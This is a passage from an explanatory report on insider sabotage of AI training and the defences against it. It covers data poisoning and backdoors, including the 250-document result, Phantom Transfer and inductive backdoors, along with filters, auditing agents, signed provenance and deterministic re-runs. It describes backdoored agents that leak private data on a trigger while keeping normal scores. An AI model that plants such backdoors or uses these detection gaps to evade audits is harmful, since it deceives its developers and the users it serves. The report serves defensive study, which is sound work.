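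These accidents are much weaker evidence about how long a deliberate backdoor would last. Nobody tries to hide an accident, so the logs are intact and the person responsible can help explain them. A saboteur might delete the logs or, like Jia Tan, offer a false explanation. An accident also has no target, so a wrong setting that escaped notice does not show that someone could have used it to produce one particular behaviour without changing anything else. Researchers have to test that separately by planting such behaviour in test models.

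### Half a second in a training run

Freund was lucky that he could compare logins using the old library with logins using the new one. A similar anomaly might appear in several measurements of a training run, but developers usually do a large run only once, so they may have no clean run to compare it with.

The obvious signal to watch is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. Engineers track it throughout training as it falls. If someone reversed the direction of the weight adjustments, as the unsigned report alleges happened at ByteDance, the loss would very probably jump or stop falling. But the loss can also jump suddenly in runs no one has tampered with, such as when a batch contains unusual text, so a jump alone would not indicate sabotage.

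A data-only attack, in which the attacker only adds or changes training examples, would hardly move the loss curve. Suppose one token in 100,000 belongs to a planted example, which would be 60 million tokens in a mix the size of Olmo 3's. If the model's loss on these tokens were 5 points higher than on ordinary text, the average loss would rise by 5 divided by 100,000, or 0.00005. The loss normally varies by far more than that from one batch to the next, so the attacker would only have to avoid putting many planted examples into the same batch. Post-training uses much smaller datasets, so the same number of planted examples would make up a larger share of the data, but that share may still be too small to stand out.

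The closest parallel to Freund's observation would be a slower training step. A step is one round of reading a batch of data and adjusting the weights. Malicious code that added half a second to each of a million steps would lengthen a run by almost six days, and engineers responsible for an expensive cluster would want to know why. They might first suspect a faulty processor or a congested network, both ordinary causes of delay. Competent malicious code could also be much faster than the xz backdoor's start-up search. Planted data would cause no delay, because the cluster processes a poisoned sentence as fast as a clean one of the same length.

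File hashes can expose someone who swaps an approved data file or a saved checkpoint, but only if somebody recorded the hash beforehand and compares it with the hash of the file the cluster actually reads. A data-only attacker can avoid a mismatch by planting the poisoned examples before anyone records the hash. The approved file then contains those examples, and its hash will match every time, much as SolarWinds' signature was valid on a backdoored binary.

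Developers regularly test checkpoints on standard sets of questions. If an insider had quietly damaged the weights, the scores might drop and the developer could go back to the last good checkpoint. But a backdoor with a rare trigger should leave the scores almost unchanged. A secret loyalty without a fixed trigger might shift some answers, though only on tests related to the interests it serves, and most standard mathematics or coding tests are not.

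So a careful data-only attack could leave all four measurements looking normal, but it could still be detected in other ways. The clue that led FireEye to the SolarWinds backdoor had nothing to do with how Orion performed. An AI developer might similarly notice that someone had added files to a dataset without a good reason, although an insider whose job is to prepare data would usually have one. The planted examples would also remain in the stored dataset unless the attacker removed them, and anyone with access could look for them.

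## Reviewing training data for planted examples

In experiments, automated reviewers have found every planted example in some training datasets and almost none in others. Detection seems to depend mainly on whether the examples contain anything a reviewer could recognise.

### Why reading the data might work

Training data is easier to review than source code in some ways. Most of it is ordinary text that non-programmers can read. The developer usually holds the whole dataset and can search all of it. If a reviewer finds one suspicious example, searching for a phrase from it may turn up the others, and the files that contain them may show who added them.

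Nobody could read a whole pre-training dataset, but a post-training dataset may be small enough to read. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) used Alpaca, a public dataset of 52,000 instructions with answers. One person spending half a minute on each example would finish in about eleven working weeks. Large developers probably use bigger datasets, but they can also employ several readers.

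Post-training data would be the easiest to review, and post-training is also where an insider has the greatest advantage over an outsider. Yet Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet these data less rigorously than pre-training data. Developers know that outsiders try to poison the public web, but may underestimate the risk from their own staff.

Simple filters work well against crude poisoning. Draganov and colleagues tried two on a public dataset in which the word "BadMagick" triggers a backdoor. One filter looked for words that were unusually common compared with a normal dataset. The other used a language model to read 1,000 examples, list suspicious themes, and then remove every example that matched one. Both caught all the planted examples. The word filter raised no false alarms, while the language model wrongly flagged 6% of the other examples, which lacked the trigger but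 were still objectionable.

### How few documents it takes

Earlier studies of pre-training assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data. That would make large models hard to poison, since even 0.1% of a very large dataset is a lot of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) and found that the number of planted documents mattered much more than the percentage.

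They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, usually on about 20 tokens of text per weight. Each model's data contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents, scattered at random. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-weight models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

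The planted behaviour was very simple, with the model writing gibberish when its input contained the trigger. Each planted document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. A reviewer who opened one might take it for a badly copied web page, much as xz's developers had no reason to doubt that a "corrupt" test file was meant to be corrupt.

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it in a pretrained model without further training. A real attacker would probably want something more useful, such as insecure code, which might take more documents. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

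They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where they trained a model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many planted examples the attack needed.

More complicated behaviour seems to take more data. Lamerton and Roger used about 60,000 conversations to train a model to be secretly loyal to a politician, including many that taught it when not to act on that loyalty. The model then showed the loyalty in about 70% of the test conversations where it was supposed to. Under matched conditions, a backdoor with a fixed trigger worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 examples. A reviewer looking for a secret loyalty may therefore have many more planted examples to find than the 250-document result suggests.

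### What a 99.9% filter lets through

Developers have to rely on automatic filters for pre-training data. Banerjee and Aarne use the 250-document result to calculate how accurate a filter would have to be. They assume 1,150 tokens per document, or 287,500 planted tokens in total, and a model with 5 trillion weights trained on 100 trillion tokens.

Suppose the filter catches 99.9% of planted documents. One in 1,000 gets through, so the attacker has to plant 250,000 documents for 250 to survive. That is about 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the dataset. If the filter catches only 99%, 25,000 documents are enough. (Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680 tokens per planted document. Using their figure raises the percentages by about half but leaves the number of documents the same.)

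The most important assumption is that 250 documents would still be enough. The required number did not rise with scale in the experiments, but the imagined dataset is nearly 400 times as large as the largest one tested, which is a long way to extrapolate. If the number instead grew in proportion to the dataset, about 96,000 documents would have to survive the filter, and the attacker would have to plant 96 million. The calculation also assumes that the backdoor triggers a behaviour as simple as writing gibberish and that it survives post-training.

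It also assumes that the filter catches 99.9% of whatever the attacker plants. An insider who has studied the filter could write documents that nearly all get through, and would then need to plant just over 250 of them. A filter's average accuracy on known kinds of poison is weak evidence of its accuracy against someone who can test documents on it first.

Banerjee and Aarne also leave out false alarms, though they point out that real filters would discard a lot of harmless text. At 1,150 tokens each, 100 trillion tokens make about 87 billion documents, so a filter that wrongly flagged 1% of them would discard 870 million. If an attacker planted 250,000 similar documents, the filter would reject nearly all of them, but they would be easy to overlook because they would make up only about one in 3,500 of the rejected documents. A developer could still find them by searching the rejected documents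 for unusual recurring phrases, as long as the attacker had used such a phrase.

### Reading a random sample

A developer can also have people read a random sample. Suppose a post-training dataset contains a million examples, 250 of which are planted, and reviewers read 10,000 of them at random. Each planted example has a 1% chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample misses all 250 is 0.99^250, or about 8%, so the reviewers have about a 92% chance of reading at least one.

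They also have to recognise it. If they recognise only one in every 100 planted examples they read, each planted example has a 0.01% chance of being read and recognised. The chance that they catch at least one of the 250 falls to 1 − 0.9999^250, or about 2.5%. To get back to 92%, they would have to read the entire dataset. If they could learn to recognise half of the planted examples they read, reading the original 10,000 would give them a 71% chance of catching at least one.

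The recognition rates in this example are invented, but a developer can measure its own. Banerjee and Aarne recommend "canary testing", in which the developer plants malicious examples to see whether its filters catch them. The same test would work on human reviewers. However, it measures only how well they recognise the kinds of poison the developer thought of, so reviewers could score well and still miss other kinds.

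### Answers with nothing visibly wrong

A reviewer can understand every word of a training example and still not know what it will teach the model, especially in combination with thousands of others. Draganov and colleagues built the Phantom Transfer attack to exploit this.

Researchers told a language model to favour a particular target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to write short answers to instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They then removed every answer that mentioned the target or that another model flagged as favouring it. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be brief. When the instruction was to explain what an API is, for instance, the answer was "A software intermediary." Other models trained on these answers, including models from a different company, still came to favour the target. Nobody has identified which features of the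 text pass on the preference.

The researchers then gave a reviewing model an unrealistic amount of help. They told it the target, how the attack worked and which model had written the answers, and showed it some examples. It caught between 1.4% and 5.8% of the planted answers, depending on the target. One answer it removed from the UK dataset listed things people forget to buy for a party, including "bin liners", the British term for trash bags. A reviewing model without this help caught at most 1.2% of the planted answers, and it wrongly flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset.

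Removing so few answers made little difference. The researchers asked the trained models 50 variants of "Name your favourite...". GPT-4.1 named the UK in 50% of its answers when they had removed a random 10% of the planted data, and in 56% when the well-informed reviewer had filtered it. When another model had rewritten every answer before training, GPT-4.1 still named the UK 44% of the time.

Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences that work on the data and concluded that developers cannot rely on any of them to stop this attack. But a few helped more than that suggests. Rewriting the answers cut GPT-4.1 mini's mentions of Reagan from 78% to 24%. A classifier trained on examples of the planted data completely stopped one of the four attacks it was tested on, though a real developer would not have such examples.

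An insider would also have trouble using this attack without being noticed. In the main experiments, every example in the dataset was planted. The attack's strength depended on the planted share of the data, not the number of planted examples, so 2,000 planted examples in a dataset of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000. A version with a trigger, where mentioning Reagan made a model favour Catholicism, used 25,000 planted examples in a dataset of 50,000. An insider would have to supply a large part of a post-training dataset, and signed records of where the data came from might reveal that even if the text looked harmless.

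Together, the two findings do not show that 250 unrecognisable examples can plant a backdoor. The trigger and the gibberish were plainly visible in the 250 documents. The purpose of the Phantom Transfer examples was much better hidden, but the method needed far more of the data. It also planted only preferences, such as a favourite country, and nobody has shown that it could plant a habit such as writing insecure code. Draganov and colleagues thought the planted answers looked harmless, but did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern.

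### Backdoors that appear nowhere in the data

Jan Betley and colleagues describe another way to hide a backdoor in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025). Models generalise from their training examples, as a pupil who has seen 2, 4 and 6 continues with 8. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the experiments showed that a model can infer both a trigger and the associated harmful behaviour, though neither appears in the training data. In another of the paper's experiments, a model trained on facts about Hitler took on a Hitler persona.

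Searching the training data for the trigger won't find planted examples that don't contain it. A reviewer who judges each example separately may also find nothing wrong, because each one can be harmless and the clue is in what they have in common.

Banerjee and Aarne write that they know of no technique for detecting inductive backdoors, which may be a little too pessimistic. Draganov and colleagues ran their filters on two of Betley's datasets, the one about Hitler and one about Israeli dishes. A reviewing model that knew what to look for caught every planted example in both, with almost no false alarms. The word filter caught all of the planted examples in the first dataset and none in the second. So these examples could get past a reviewer who did not know about the attack, but unlike those in Phantom Transfer, they did not get past one who did. A developer checking for sabotage normally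 would not know about the attack.

### Auditors that found the tampering

Some AI companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and a customer can use this to remove the model's safeguards. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested whether a language model could catch such customers. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 access to the fine-tuning data and to the model before and after fine-tuning, and asked it to rate the risk from 0 to 10 without telling it what kind of attack to expect.

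The researchers tested the auditor 20 times on each of eight attacks and five harmless datasets. They chose attacks that ordinary content filters miss because each training example seems harmless by itself. A developer using the auditor must choose the minimum rating that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms.

| What the auditor could do | Caught with no false alarms | Caught with 1% false alarms | Caught with 5% false alarms |
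|---|---|---|---|
| Read the training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Read the data and question both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Use every tool, including summaries of the whole dataset and tailored safety tests | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Read the data and question both models, with ten audits pooled | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The false-alarm rates are rough because they come from only 100 audits, 20 for each of five harmless datasets, so a single false alarm changes the rate by one percentage point. Some of the false alarms had a reasonable basis. One harmless dataset taught a model Kashmiri, and afterwards the model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests. Auditors who could question the models had more chances to find such accidental faults, which may help explain why they did slightly worse than auditors who could only read the data.

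The data were most useful for deciding what to test. In one attack, the customer taught the model a cipher so that it would answer harmful questions in code. The auditor worked out the cipher from three training examples and used it to ask the original and fine-tuned models how to make a bomb. The original model gave a confused reply, but the fine-tuned one answered the question. In another attack, the auditor noticed a trigger in the data and confirmed that it switched off the model's refusals. Reading training examples can therefore help an auditor even when it doesn't settle whether someone has tampered with the data.

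Other attacks were harder to find. One hid harmful examples in a dataset where 99% of the examples were harmless. Auditors that looked at only a few examples tended to miss it, but a summary of the whole dataset helped them find it. The hardest attack to find used number sequences written by a misaligned model. When auditors flagged this data, it was often because the wording of the instructions seemed suspicious, not because they had found anything in the numbers.

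Egler and colleagues let their auditor question a pre-fine-tuning version of the model that they assumed was harmless, and it had to explain the effect of only one dataset. Someone checking for an insider may not have these advantages, because the insider may have tampered with several stages of training or started before the earliest trusted checkpoint. However, the auditor was a 2025 model that usually took only about 20 steps, and a stronger model with more time might catch more.

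Lamerton and Roger also had some success with reading the data. They gave a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, 100 random conversations from each training dataset and asked it to rate how concerning each one was. The ratings helped identify planted conversations even when these made up only 3.125% of the data, although more of the top-rated conversations were harmless as the planted share fell. The planted conversations were fairly easy to recognize, because they showed an assistant encouraging acts such as political violence. They were also easy to sample, since 100 random conversations include about three planted ones at a share of 3.125%. If only 250 conversations in a million are planted, 100 random ones include none about 97.5% of the time.

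### Filters that look for the wrong thing

Companies already use guard models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe text. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested four of them on training data for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by browsing websites or using software tools. The planted examples taught an agent to send private information to an attacker when it saw a trigger.

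When the researchers planted the examples directly in the data, no guard model caught more than 7.8% of them. The model that caught the most also flagged 51.8% of the harmless examples in the same test. Those examples came from a simulated online shop, and the model flagged customers' addresses and credit card numbers. A shop agent has to handle such details, so the reviewer needs to know where the agent is sending them and whether the task requires it.

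In a second experiment, the researchers put malicious instructions on web pages and let another agent collect training data from them, so the instructions ended up in the examples. This time, one guard model caught 69.3% of the planted web examples with no false alarms. But it missed more than 370 of the 1,242, and in the earlier web experiment 225 planted examples had some effect.

An imperfect filter may still defeat an attack if the attacker has planted barely enough examples. In the shop experiment, 40 planted examples had no effect, 80 worked about 1% of the time, and 100 worked about 97% of the time. Removing 60 of the 100 might therefore have made the backdoor useless. An attacker could plant more, but that would give reviewers more to find.

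Developers can also examine how an example changes the model instead of reading its text. *GradSentry* (2026) presents a filter that calculates how each example would adjust the weights during fine-tuning. In its experiments, planted examples produced adjustments with a measurably different mathematical structure from those of clean ones, and the filter removed them without harming the model's ordinary performance. This could help detect planted examples that look harmless to every reader. But Phantom Transfer survived four other filters that used a model's numerical representation of each example instead of its wording, so a developer should test any new filter against similar attacks before relying on it. The researchers tested GradSentry only on supervised fine-tuning, so it's unclear whether it would work on pre-training data.

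Banerjee and Aarne suggest that developers divide the work between teams so that no one who prepares data knows every filter it must pass, which would make the filters harder for an insider to evade. They acknowledge that this slows the work and may make the filters worse. A few people would still understand the whole system, and one of them could be the saboteur.

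## Approving, recording and repeating a training run

Reviewers can read a planted example without recognising it, so a developer also needs controls that don't depend on understanding the data. It can require two people to approve each change, keep signed records of what went into a training run, and repeat parts of the run to see whether they produce the same weights. Software teams use the same controls, and the attacks on xz and SolarWinds show some of their limits.

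### A second approver

Jia Tan pushed the malicious test files straight into the xz repository and packed the release archive alone. If the project had required two people to approve every change and every release, Collin would have had to look at the files and the archive. Banerjee and Aarne recommend two-person approval for changes to datasets, updates to the filters that screen the data, and model releases. They also recommend that someone independent confirm before a release that the model matches the approved checkpoint. A log would record who approved the release, what tests the model went through and how it should behave.

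The code that scores a model's answers in reinforcement learning needs a second approver at least as much as a dataset does. Changing a few lines of it can alter what the model learns from every answer it scores, and reviewing those lines takes far less time than reading a dataset.

Approval has to apply to one exact file. Someone who approved the xz repository would not have seen the altered script, because it was only in the archive. An AI developer can tie approval to one exact file by recording the hash of the approved dataset and making the training program reject any file with a different hash. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest write-once storage, which prevents anyone from overwriting a saved file.

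But a second approver can fail too. At xz, only Collin could have filled that role, and after a pressure campaign and two years of useful free help, he had little energy or reason to question Jia Tan's work. He apparently missed the sabotage of the Landlock check, and he could not have read the scrambled test files. He might have caught the altered script, though, by comparing the archive with one he had generated himself.

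Approvers can also become less careful without anyone pressuring them. Someone who approves forty dataset changes a week from a friendly colleague, all of them fine so far, will probably stop reading closely. Drawing the approver at random from another team would at least keep a saboteur from working on one person for months. The developer could also test approvers by occasionally submitting a harmful change. These checks take time, and Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of their proposed security measures slow work enough to put companies off adopting them.

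A rule that exists only on paper is easy to evade. The person who changed Grok's system prompt in May 2025, for example, bypassed xAI's review process. Even if software enforces the rule, the software's administrator can switch off the enforcement, and an executive can order the administrator to do so.

### What Anthropic has published about insiders

Anthropic publishes a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of safety goals with target dates. In the October 2026 version, one goal is to reach an "eyes on everything" state by 1 January 2027. The company wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. One stated reason is to make sure that nobody has manipulated the training of its models. The records would have to cover changes made outside version control. At ByteDance, according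 to the unsigned report, the intern made his changes inside containers that version control did not track.

A second goal, due in July 2027, is to harden internal systems against attempts to compromise model weights or training. Anthropic has redacted parts of the public roadmap, partly to avoid informing attackers, so outsiders can't fully judge the plan.

Anthropic has also stopped routinely reviewing a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards for conflicts with the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. It stopped because the review had found nothing that existing checks had missed. A later repeat on a sample of training data also found nothing.

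Dropping a check that duplicates others is reasonable, but the clean results are weak evidence against sabotage. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of earlier versions of the roadmap, the review looked for egregious conflicts that Claude could detect. The sample could have missed a few hundred planted examples, or the examples could have looked harmless. Anthropic would have learned more from canary testing, which means planting examples itself and checking whether the review found them.

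*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the 2026 version of Anthropic's main safety policy also requires security against insider threats and recommends that the industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive. The staff who would enforce a two-person rule ultimately report to executives, which makes the recommendation important but also much harder to carry out than to make.

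### A voluntary accord and an untested law

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They also agreed to appoint an internal team to check these controls, work with an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee both.

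None of the commitments quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) mentions employees who tamper with training. But the accord says companies need controls to ensure their technology "behaves as intended", which is broad enough to include sabotage, so an auditor could either check for it or leave it out. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document specifies no common auditor or single testing method. Still, an outside auditor who reports to the board is one of the few controls that might catch a dishonest executive.

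An executive order from June 2026 deals with a later stage. Newsday (2026) reports that it lets the federal government vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees.

Criminal law may deter some insiders. Banerjee and Aarne write that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Prosecutors would probably bring other cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested that law on an employee who used legitimate access to subvert a model.

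Anthropic also has a compliance framework for SB 53, a California law on the most advanced AI models. It covers protecting model weights and the risk of "AI sabotage", which seems to mean sabotage by a model, not by the people who train it. Protecting the weights would help against a swapped checkpoint but would not stop someone from planting examples in the training data.

### What a valid signature proves

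The SolarWinds attackers exploited a gap between the files people approved and the files the build used. Signed records are meant to prevent this kind of gap. The simplest record is a signed hash of the finished model. If the developer checks the hash whenever it loads the model, an insider can't replace the weights unnoticed without also getting the signing key or disabling the check. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has a standard for this called OpenSSF Model Signing. Its tool hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes and signs the list.

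A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed exactly these files. SolarWinds' signature on Orion proved little more than that, because the company's automated system signed whatever it had just compiled. A system that automatically signs the last checkpoint of every training run would also sign a poisoned model.

A provenance record adds information about how the model was made. For a training run, it would list hashes of the dataset, the training code, the settings and any earlier checkpoint the run started from. At the stricter levels of SLSA, the build platform writes and signs this record, and the people who start a build have no access to the signing key. The same arrangement for training would prevent an ordinary researcher from forging the record of a run, but it would offer less protection against someone who controls the platform, as the SolarWinds intruders did.

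Some processors can shield a program from the machine's operator and sign a statement of what they ran, so that the operator would not have to be trusted as much. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, point out that using them slows training, and that all the guarantees fail if an attacker extracts the key from even one processor.

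Records are harder to keep during training than afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne note that the weights change constantly, so there is no fixed hash to check them against. A full record would include the weights before and after each step, the batch of data, the random seeds and several other items, and they expect this to take far too much storage. A model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each takes 200 gigabytes, so saving it after each of a million steps would take 200 petabytes for the weights alone. Saving only a 32-byte hash of the weights after each step would take 32 megabytes. But a hash can't restore the weights, so a developer would probably record hashes often and save full checkpoints less often.

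After training, the developer can also check that users' answers come from the approved weights. Anthropic has built a prototype that does this on its production systems, because it expects sophisticated attackers may one day modify its models after training. While developing it, the company began signing all the tokenized text that passes between its internal systems. It reports that signing has already helped it catch one extremely rare and harmless error. Nobody had planted the error as a test, so catching it is modest evidence that the check works.

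### Why two identical runs differ

An auditor can check a record by repeating the training and comparing the hashes, much as SolarWinds now compares its parallel builds. However, two runs of the same training usually end with different weights even when nobody has tampered with either.

Some of the differences come from deliberate randomness, such as shuffling the data, and a developer can remove them by recording and reusing the random seed. The rest come mostly from rounding. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits of any number can get two different totals when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds away each 0.4 and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then rounds 100.8 to 101. Real processors keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result.

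Training mostly runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which divide each large sum among thousands of small processes called threads. In many programs, each thread adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on tiny delays in fetching data from memory. Different types of GPU also divide the work differently. Srivastava and colleagues fixed the software version, random seed and settings, and got identical results repeatedly on one type of GPU, but other types produced different models. Such models can be about equally accurate overall and still give very different answers to particular inputs.

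*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists what an exact rebuild depends on, including the code, data, settings, software versions, chips and the connections between chips. The Model Openness Framework, a Linux Foundation scheme, grades how much of a model its developer has released. Hatta points out that even its top grade, with all 17 components published, doesn't guarantee that a rebuild will give identical weights. The Open Source AI Definition requires less, only enough information for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. That may be enough for research, but it is of little use for finding sabotage, because a model with a rare trigger and a clean rebuild would probably pass the same tests.

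### What repeatable training costs

Developers can force processors to add numbers in a fixed order, but this often slows the calculation. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that one set of rewritten programs multiplies matrices, the main operation in training, about 20% more slowly than Nvidia's standard library. Intel warns that fixing the method of calculation in one of its own libraries can more than halve the speed. PyTorch also has a deterministic mode, but it guarantees the same result only for one release on one platform. An auditor repeating a run years later would therefore have to find the old software and chips.

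At least one large developer reports that it has largely solved the speed problem. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes low-level programs that are deterministic in pre-training, post-training and everyday use, with "minimal performance overhead". In one part of the calculation, for example, each section of a GPU now keeps its own running total, and the program adds these totals at the end in a fixed order. DeepSeek also replaced Nvidia's matrix library with its own, because results from Nvidia's could change with the batch size.

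DeepSeek says determinism helps its engineers track down hardware faults and sudden jumps in the loss, and doesn't present it as a defence against sabotage. Its account of these programs doesn't report repeating a full training run. Still, the account suggests that a developer can make training repeatable for ordinary engineering reasons and then use that for auditing with little extra work. An outside auditor would still need DeepSeek's data and a similar cluster.

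Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the model learns from answers it writes itself. A serving program generates these answers, and a separate training program adjusts the weights. *Detent* (2026) notes that the two programs can compute different probabilities for the same token. The serving program also processes requests in batches, and its rounding can depend on which requests share a batch. If this changes one token, the rest of the answer may change too, and so may what the model learns from it. Several research groups have made the two programs' results match bit for bit by removing this dependence on the batch.

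An auditor could avoid the problem by recording the answers and repeating only the weight adjustments. But someone would have to check separately that the recorded answers came from the model and that the scores came from the approved reward code.

### Finding the exact step where two runs part

Srivastava and colleagues wanted auditors to be able to repeat a run on a different type of GPU from the one the trainer used. They imagined a client who pays another company to train a model and later suspects the company of planting a backdoor.

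In their method, the trainer and the auditor both calculate with more digits than the model needs and round the results at regular points. The rounding removes nearly all the small differences between GPUs. Occasionally a result lies so close to a rounding boundary that one GPU would round up and the other down. The trainer therefore logs its rounding choices, and the auditor copies them in those cases. In the experiments this took at most about 25 corrections per training step, and the final weights matched exactly across three types of GPU. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

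If the weights don't match, the two sides can find where their runs diverged. Each side arranges its checkpoint hashes in a tree, with each higher hash calculated from the hashes below it, so the top hash covers the whole run. They compare the top hashes, then follow the earliest difference down the tree. For a million checkpoints, this takes about 20 comparisons. A judge can then settle the dispute by repeating only the short stretch of training between the last matching checkpoint and the first that differs.

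A dishonest trainer could try to tamper with the log of rounding choices. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer could not insert an arbitrary backdoor this way, because the auditor copies so few choices from the log and the trainer must still use the agreed data. They leave a full analysis to later work. Some earlier schemes are easier to cheat because the trainer's weights only have to be close to the auditor's. Other researchers have shown how to forge a passing result under these schemes.

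The experiments were small. The larger of the two models was GPT-2, with 117 million weights, which the researchers fine-tuned on 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare. Olmo 3's pre-training mix has more than five million times as many tokens. The researchers also left training across many GPUs, which every large model needs, to future work.

Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust an auditor, but they are much further from practical use. One such system took 22 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million weights, while the method based on repetition took about six seconds for a comparable step.

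### Re-running ten segments out of a hundred

Repeating a whole run takes about as much computing as the original, so an auditor might repeat only part of it. Suppose the developer has saved checkpoints that divide a deterministic run into 100 equal segments. To check one segment, the auditor loads the checkpoint at its start, trains on the recorded data in the recorded order, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If an insider has altered one segment, re-running 10 chosen at random gives the auditor a 10% chance of finding it, and a 90% chance requires re-running 90.

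If the insider has altered 10 segments, re-running 10 finds at least one of them about 67% of the time. A careful insider would therefore put all the changes in one segment, which could easily hold 250 planted documents. The auditor should choose the segments only after the developer has signed the hashes, or the insider could avoid altering the chosen ones. Re-running all of the supervised fine-tuning would also make sense, because it usually takes much less compute to repeat than pre-training and gives insiders more opportunity.

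These figures apply only if the insider did something that isn't in the records, such as editing the weights or swapping a data file while the cluster was reading it. If the poison is in the recorded data, every segment matches, so even re-running all 100 finds nothing. Someone who rebuilt xz from its compromised archive would have been falsely reassured in the same way.

The auditor needs both the records and the re-run to catch a swapped data file. If the log contains the hash of the original file, the re-run uses that file and produces weights that don't match those from the first run. If the log contains the hash of the replacement, the weights match, but the hash differs from the one that two people approved.

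A tampered training library would also produce a perfect match if the auditor used the same copy. Wheeler dealt with this problem in compilers by using a second, independent compiler, but a second training library would normally add numbers in a different order and give different weights. DeepSeek can partly avoid this difference by making programs in its newer programming language follow the same order of operations as hand-written versions, so that both give identical results. Engineers use this to check for mistakes, and an auditor could use it to check individual parts of the calculation for tampering. The two versions are not fully independent, because they still depend on similar compilers and the same chips.

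A faulty chip or an unrecorded setting could also cause a mismatch, so a mismatch is not proof of sabotage. The auditor would at least know which segment to investigate.

### Where training leaves the better record

In some ways, a developer can document a training run better than most companies document their software builds. Developers already save checkpoints and measure the loss at each one, so, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, crude damage to the weights stands out against the expected curve. If training is deterministic, an auditor can also use those checkpoints to trace a mismatch to a particular stretch of the run, whereas an auditor investigating a mismatch between software builds often has only the finished binaries to compare. Large training runs are also rare, so a company can give each one more attention than it could give software it builds many times a day.

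Outsiders can check software more easily than AI training. Malka could rebuild xz from past states of the NixOS package collection without asking anyone's permission. Almost nobody outside a large AI company has the data or the computing power to repeat one of its training runs, so the public has to rely on the company or on an auditor the company lets in.

Software records are also easier to interpret, because a reviewer can usually read a changed line of code and work out what it does. If a dataset's history shows that a colleague added 2,000 examples, the reviewer knows whom to ask about them, but may have to train a model with and without the examples to find out their effect.

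## Testing the finished model for hidden behaviour

Once investigators suspected xz and Orion, they could take the software apart, as FireEye did by decompiling Orion. The malicious part of xz was machine code, which takes longer to read than decompiled code, but every instruction has a fixed meaning that the processor's maker has published. An analyst can see that an instruction compares two values and jumps elsewhere if they match, then follow the jump. Analysts could therefore work out what the xz backdoor did without the key that activated it.

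Researchers can't yet read a model's weights like this. The same weight may contribute to answers about cooking and about computer security. A planted behaviour probably involves many weights that also affect ordinary answers, so an auditor can't isolate one part of the file as the backdoor.

But auditors can ask a model as many questions as they can pay for, using thousands of identical copies that don't remember earlier questions. They can also make it begin an answer with words they choose. If they have the weights, they can record its activations, which are the numbers it computes between an input and its answer, and compare them with those of an earlier checkpoint.

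Black-box tests use only the model's answers, while white-box tests also use its weights or activations. Banerjee and Aarne think black-box tests alone are unlikely to uncover even a basic backdoor. They recommend running both kinds automatically at every checkpoint, since testing only the final model can't show which stage of training introduced a problem.

### A backdoored agent with good scores

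Standard benchmarks are a poor check for backdoors. Boisvert and colleagues trained agents to leak private information when they saw a trigger, and also measured how well the agents did their jobs. One agent leaked the information in 99.7% of the test tasks and completed about as many tasks as agents trained on clean data. In another experiment, training on poisoned data raised task success from 23% to 44%.

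More training did little to stop the leaks. The researchers put the first agent through reinforcement learning that rewarded it only for completing tasks. Its success rate rose by about ten percentage points, but it leaked data as often as before. Leaking didn't stop the agent from finishing a task, so the reward didn't penalize it. Fine-tuning backdoored agents on thousands of clean examples also left the leak rate above 90%.

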